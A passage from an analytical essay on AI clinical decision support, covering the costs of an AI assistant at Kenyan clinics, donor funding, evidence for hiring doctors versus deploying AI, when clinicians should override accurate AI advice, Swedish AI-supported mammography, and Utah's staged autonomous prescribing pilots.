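The cost of clinicians' extra time could easily outweigh the saving. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 minutes without. Over 25,000 visits, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit is about 1,425 hours, or roughly 70% of a full-time officer's working year. At $4 an hour, that would cost $5,700, nearly six times the cost of the model. Even at 71 cents an hour, the extra time would cost more than the model. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so this cost may be small.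 A clinic should measure it before deciding that the AI saves money.

The budget also leaves out computers, internet access and the records software that the AI depends on. Penda has used electronic records since 2017, but a clinic with paper files would have to buy all of this first. Penda and its software supplier charge $700 to set up a demonstration copy of the system and up to $500 a month to host it, which gives some indication of the price. A network of clinics could share such costs, but a single clinic might pay several times more for hosting than for the model.

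If the trial's best estimate is right, $1,000 spent on the model would prevent about 125 treatment failures a year at this clinic, or one for every $8, which would be excellent value. But the plausible range runs from 325 failures prevented to 25 caused, so a funder can't yet count on any benefit.

### Where the new money is going

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a joint program in January 2026 to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* puts the commitment at $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support". That is $50,000 per clinic, enough to run the model for 50 years at an average Penda clinic, so most of the money will have to go to something else. The description doesn't separate spending on staff from spending on software, so the share for people is unclear.

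Amazon Web Services has announced a larger program that will provide $100 million in AI and cloud computing resources over five years, according to Njaaga, in *Sh13bn initiative targets global healthcare gaps through AI*. Whitehead (2026), in *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects*, reports that Kenyan health providers are among the participants. Computing credits can't be used to pay nurses or buy antibiotics. They help staff only indirectly, if they cover something the provider would otherwise have paid for in cash.

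Horizon 1000 came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the US foreign aid agency (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). A clinic that has lost money for staff or medicine may now find it easier to get AI.

### The case for technology first

Training a doctor takes years, and even a rapid expansion of medical schools would leave clinics short of millions of workers for a long time. Meanwhile, software could reach clinical officers who already see patients. Fortune (2026) reports that Bill Gates calls AI a "game changer" for access to good care. He also argues that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries have benefited would deepen health inequality, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026).

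The AI gave Njeri a useful second opinion on a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day. She also says only about half of the AI's recommendations are helpful, though the others are seldom wrong.

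A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is a fair example of what the trial may have been too small to measure. However, the alert was useful because a specialist was available to confirm the diagnosis and treat the child.

### The case for people first

Advice does little good if nobody can act on it. The Kenyan trial classified about half of the patients assessed for diabetes risk as at risk, but clinics tested only 5.1% of those in the AI group and 5.8% of the others. Among patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17% in the AI group and 24% in the other group started treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial does not show whether the obstacle was money, supplies, time or the patients' own wishes, but more alerts alone did not remove it.

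A death in the 2025 study also shows that an alert's usefulness depends on a person seeing it. The infant who died had arrived with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level, and AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet reliably appear.

There is also better evidence that doctors save lives than that AI does. *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2023) reports an experiment in Nigeria that randomly assigned communities a new doctor, an extra mid-level provider or nobody. Deaths fell where a doctor arrived but not where a mid-level provider did. According to the American Economic Association, a doctor reduced deaths in the first week of life by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 125 to 200 births.

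This is a strong argument for hiring doctors, but not for hiring staff regardless of their training. Okeke concludes that the quality of care matters as well as the number of staff. Supporters of AI could reply that the software is meant to raise the quality of mid-level care. It may do so as models improve, but in Kano the LLM did not bring health workers' plans noticeably closer to those of doctors.

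Supervision can also improve care without waiting for new doctors. Dunsch, Evans and colleagues tested management support at 80 public health facilities in Nigeria (*Management Supervision and Health Care*). Facilities that received detailed improvement plans and nine months of regular visits made large short-term improvements in the practices their own staff controlled. Penda's coaching also used regular contact and feedback on what people had done.

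### A split that depends on the clinic

A clinic like Penda's already has a laboratory, a pharmacy, electronic records and regular audits. Spending $1,000 a year on the model is a reasonable bet there, as long as the clinic also pays for coaching and monitors whether visits get longer. A rural clinic that often runs out of drugs, or has one officer for a long queue of patients, should fix those problems first. Mateen himself makes part of this argument in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails*, where he says the future of African health AI depends as much on "boring infrastructure" as on bold investment.

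Donors could apply the same reasoning to their grants. In the budget above, each dollar for the model comes with almost two dollars for the course and coaching, and possibly another six for extra consultation time. A program that offers only cloud credits leaves the clinic to pay for the rest, so donors should also give several times the value of the credits in cash for staff, tests and medicine.

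## If the AI is usually right, should clinicians still question it?

Clinicians should still question an AI that is usually right, but the more accurate it is, the stronger their reason for overriding it needs to be. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions and a clinician in 75%. If their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in three out of four disagreements, so a clinician who usually overrides it will harm more patients than they help. With an even better AI, a health system may do better to look for errors in other ways instead of asking clinicians to check every piece of advice.

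### The case for deferring

In an early study, Goh and colleagues tested 50 US physicians in late 2023 and found that access to GPT-4 barely raised their scores. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All 22 physicians whose chat records survived had used the chatbot, so failure to open it does not explain the small difference.

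Some of the gap in 2023 was probably due to poor use of the tool, so it doesn't prove that the physicians rejected good advice. The researchers refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the physicians typed whatever they liked, and nine of the 25 with access had used ChatGPT once at most. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI came with custom instructions, physicians finished within five points of it. GPT-4's score in the 2023 study also comes from only six cases, each answered three times.

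But the gap has persisted with newer models. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed 57.5% of complex cases correctly with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone diagnosed 77.1% correctly, so the participants would have done better, on average, by copying its answer. Errors caused by the AI were rare.

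The largest gap between AI and physicians appeared in October 2026, in a study in *Science* that accompanied Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

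*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how MAI-DxO has a single language model play five roles, one of which, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Supervisors who use DEFT-AI try to teach trainees to do the same. An early version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy with $2,397 of tests and visits per case, while physicians reached 20% and spent $2,963.

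Pooled results are less dramatic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians did 4.9 points better with an LLM than without (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). But the expected effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

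A much larger review, by Vaccaro and colleagues, covered 106 experiments in and outside medicine. As *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarizes it, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies, but on average did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. So when the AI is better than the person, adding the person often doesn't help. The Kenyan clinical officers may be an example, since a panel thought they mishandled most red alerts even though nearly all the advice was sound.

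### Someone has to examine the patient

Critics can object that these tests give the AI information that somebody must first get from a patient. That objection is fair for Goh's trial, in which each case came with the history, examination and test results already written out.

Microsoft's simulation offers a partial answer. MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If MAI-DxO orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

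Still, the gatekeeper gives better information than a real patient often would. It answers questions about recent travel accurately and in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a trip or not want to mention it. For questions about the abdomen, it reports what a skilled doctor felt during an examination. The physicians in the study also worked without the specialist colleagues they would normally consult about cases this hard.

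Records of real visits are hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis on the list in 84.2% of visits and the AI's top suggestion in 60.9%. They may have agreed with the AI because its suggestions were good or because they followed its lead. Microsoft plans a better test at a Boston hospital, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently.

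The reply shows that an AI needs someone to collect reliable facts, but not that this person should overrule its conclusion. It supports questioning the information the AI was given. In Heslin's chest pain case, the useful question was whether that information included the fact that pressing on the woman's chest brought the pain back. If it didn't, the clinician can add the finding and see whether the advice changes, which is often a better first step than overriding it.

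### What questioning is worth as the AI improves

The accuracy formula from the start, *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*, shows how quickly overrides lose their value. In the earlier example, the two clinicians who had learned to resist wrong advice are both right 75% of the time alone. When they disagree with wrong advice, they switch to it only 20% of the time. When they disagree with right advice, the selective clinician switches 80% of the time and the suspicious one 52%.

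| AI alone | Selective clinician with AI | Suspicious clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| 80% | 88.0% | 82.4% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 85.2% |
| 95% | 93.3% | 86.6% |
| 99% | 94.7% | 87.7% |

The suspicious clinician makes results worse when the AI is right more than about 83% of the time, and even the selective clinician does so above about 92%. With a 99% accurate AI, the selective clinician corrects six AI errors per 1,000 patients but rejects correct advice for about 50. That would be worthwhile only if an uncorrected AI error did at least eight times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

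A sensible clinician would accept more advice as the AI improved. But if the AI were right 99% of the time, a clinician who rejected four fifths of its wrong advice would have to accept its advice in about 98% of the disagreements where it was right just to break even. Even perfect judgment about when to accept the advice would rescue only seven or eight patients in 1,000, because the clinician wouldn't know the right answer for the other patients the AI got wrong.

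Experts can sometimes improve on a very accurate AI. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, software that looks for a missing bundle of nerve fibers in the fetal brain was right 97% of the time, about the same as senior clinicians (96.8%). Averaging the AI's probability with the clinician's confidence raised accuracy to 98.1%. That gain is about one case in 100, so it could be luck. It also came from a fixed formula, and no clinician decided when to overrule the AI. Junior clinicians were right 90.1% of the time, and for them the formula gave the AI more than twice as much weight as the person.

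Even with these averages, a clinician may sometimes be right to override a 99% accurate AI, because some reasons for doubt are much better than others. Suppose, using invented ratios, that a vague sense of unease is four times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right, and that a specific problem, such as advice that depends on a test nobody did, is 100 times as common. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the AI's usual accuracy to give the chance that the AI is wrong this time.

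| AI usually right | AI wrong, given vague unease | AI wrong, given a specific problem |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 98% |
| 90% | 31% | 92% |
| 99% | 4% | 50% |

Unease alone justifies overriding only the weakest of the three AIs. The specific problem makes even the best one no more reliable than a coin toss, which is a good reason to stop and call a colleague. Clinicians can also look for such a problem without overriding the AI. A clinician who opens the record, finds the test and follows the advice has lost only a few minutes.

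### Errors that cluster in certain patients

An AI can be accurate on average but do badly for one group of patients. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a complication that the AI handles poorly. It gets 59 of those 100 right and 891 of the other 900, or 95% overall. A clinician who is right 75% of the time in both groups should use their own judgment for the 100 and follow the AI for the rest. Together they would get 966 patients right, 16 more than the AI alone.

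This is a good argument for questioning the AI, but it depends on two conditions. Clinicians must know which patients belong to the second group, which few could work out from their own cases, and they must do better than the AI with those patients. If complications reduced clinicians' accuracy to 50%, relying on their own judgment for that group would lower the total to 941, below the AI's 950.

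Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients, so Melissa Beebe had some reason to distrust an alert about a man with leukemia. But that model performed poorly overall, and a more accurate AI need not have the same weaknesses. A hospital that has measured its AI's results by patient group can tell staff for which groups to be more skeptical of its advice. Telling staff to be careful with unusual patients is less useful, since nearly every patient is unusual in some way.

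### Errors that hardly ever happen

As AI errors become rarer, clinicians may get worse at noticing them, because few people search carefully for something they rarely see. A doctor who reads 20 AI recommendations a day would encounter two errors a day if the AI is right 90% of the time, about one a week at 99%, and one every ten weeks at 99.9%.

It is unclear how much this matters. AHRQ's account of complacency supports the worry, but the Berlin students did not become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses. However, their longest run was 20 diagnoses, far fewer than a thousand.

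If the worry is right, human checking may not work with a very accurate AI. In the formula, *r* falls as errors become rarer, so routine checking catches even less than the table above indicates. A hospital could add known errors to practice cases to keep people alert. Or it could stop relying on tired people to find one mistake in a thousand and instead pay a few people to audit a sample properly.

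### Who answers for the decision?

Another reply is that a person must take responsibility for a medical decision, however accurate the software is. US law is mostly based on this assumption. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, and that people are now arguing over whether doctors should be able to veto an AI.

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, and that the company says this gives the system the same legal responsibility as a prescribing doctor. A patient harmed by a bad renewal could therefore have someone to claim against even if no clinician had checked it.

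Responsibility doesn't require a clinician to review each decision. A doctor who signs off on whatever the AI recommends can be blamed for mistakes but doesn't make patients any safer. Insurance can compensate an injured patient without helping anyone prevent the next injury.

Clinicians are harder to replace when the right answer depends on what the patient wants. In Heslin's pneumonia case, the AI's estimate of the risk could be perfectly accurate, and the man might still prefer to go home. Asking him is one way of questioning the AI's advice, and it would still be necessary however accurate the AI became.

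### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Clinicians don't have to give every case the same attention. MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted the mammograms into those that one radiologist would read and those that needed two. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

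Sánchez gives the results from the trial's separate analyses.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the AI found more cancers with 44% less reading. The cancers that surfaced between screenings are the best evidence on automation bias. If the AI's reassurance had led radiologists to overlook many dangerous tumors, as one might fear from the NHS experiment, more of these cancers should have appeared in the months after screening. They did not, although the confidence interval (35% fewer to 18% more) leaves room for a modest increase.

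*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), the trial's final paper, concludes that health services may consider adopting the approach. That seems justified, though some of the extra cancers found with AI may have been ones that the next screening would have caught or that would never have caused trouble. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

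MASAI supports dividing the work between AI and radiologists, but not removing people from it, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the AI's help with detection.

### Prescribing acne cream in Utah

AI can already do some narrow tasks without a specialist checking each result. Sánchez describes a system that looks for retinopathy, a kind of eye damage. Working without a specialist in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it identified 87.2% of those who had the condition and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

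Utah is now also letting an AI issue first prescriptions on its own. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the state is giving the company Nolla Health a year to try this with acne treatments applied to the skin. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI may issue a prescription within about 15 minutes.

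ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how checking decreases in three stages.

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or one that the AI passed to a doctor.

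To move up a stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These are sensible targets for a low-risk treatment, but meeting them wouldn't show much about rare harms. If 500 patients had no serious events, the true rate could still be about one in 170. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because an AI would score lower for being right where the physicians were wrong.

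The monthly sample would detect common errors quickly and rare ones slowly. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a reviewer who read 100 would expect to find one mistake. If an update tripled the error rate, the reviewer would expect three, which could easily happen by chance in an ordinary month. A few months' delay in noticing the change may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for insulin.

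Doctronic's prescription renewal program shows why the early stages matter. Before it began, the company's data showed its AI matching doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Still, a hospital relying on the first figure would have expected about one disagreement per 100 recommendations, while the physicians reviewing renewals disagreed with about nine.

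Doctors disagree about whether Utah is moving too fast with its pilot of autonomous AI prescription renewals. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians said it had "significant concerns" about the program and a lack of safeguards, while Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, did not see it as a major worry (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, credits the program with meaningful safeguards. Physicians review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

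### What to teach at each level of accuracy

The right kind of questioning depends on how the AI compares with the person using it.

| The AI's accuracy on the task | Questioning worth teaching |
|---|---|
| Unknown, or lower than the clinician's | Reach your own answer first and use the AI's as a second opinion |
| Somewhat higher | Investigate each disagreement and override when the evidence about this patient supports it |
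| Much higher | Check that the AI has the right facts, and override only for a specific problem you can point to |
| Too high for clinicians to improve on | Collect the facts carefully, ask what the patient wants and report strange results, while auditors look for errors |

In the worked example, the third row begins at about 92%, where even the selective clinician's overrides start to do more harm than good. In practice the boundary will differ: lower where rejecting a warning could kill someone, and higher where the AI's mistakes are the greater danger. The levels apply to tasks rather than products, so the same chatbot might belong in the third row for naming a rare disease from a complete case file and in the first for deciding whether a child in the waiting room looks ill.

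Students reach each boundary at a lower level of AI accuracy than their teachers do. A student who is right 50% of the time alone, but judges advice as well as the selective clinician, would do net harm by overriding the AI once it was right more than 80% of the time. On a real ward, that student should defer to a good AI, or to a supervisor, more often than a consultant should. But students need practice at disagreeing to become consultants, and they should get much of it on written cases, where a bad override harms nobody.
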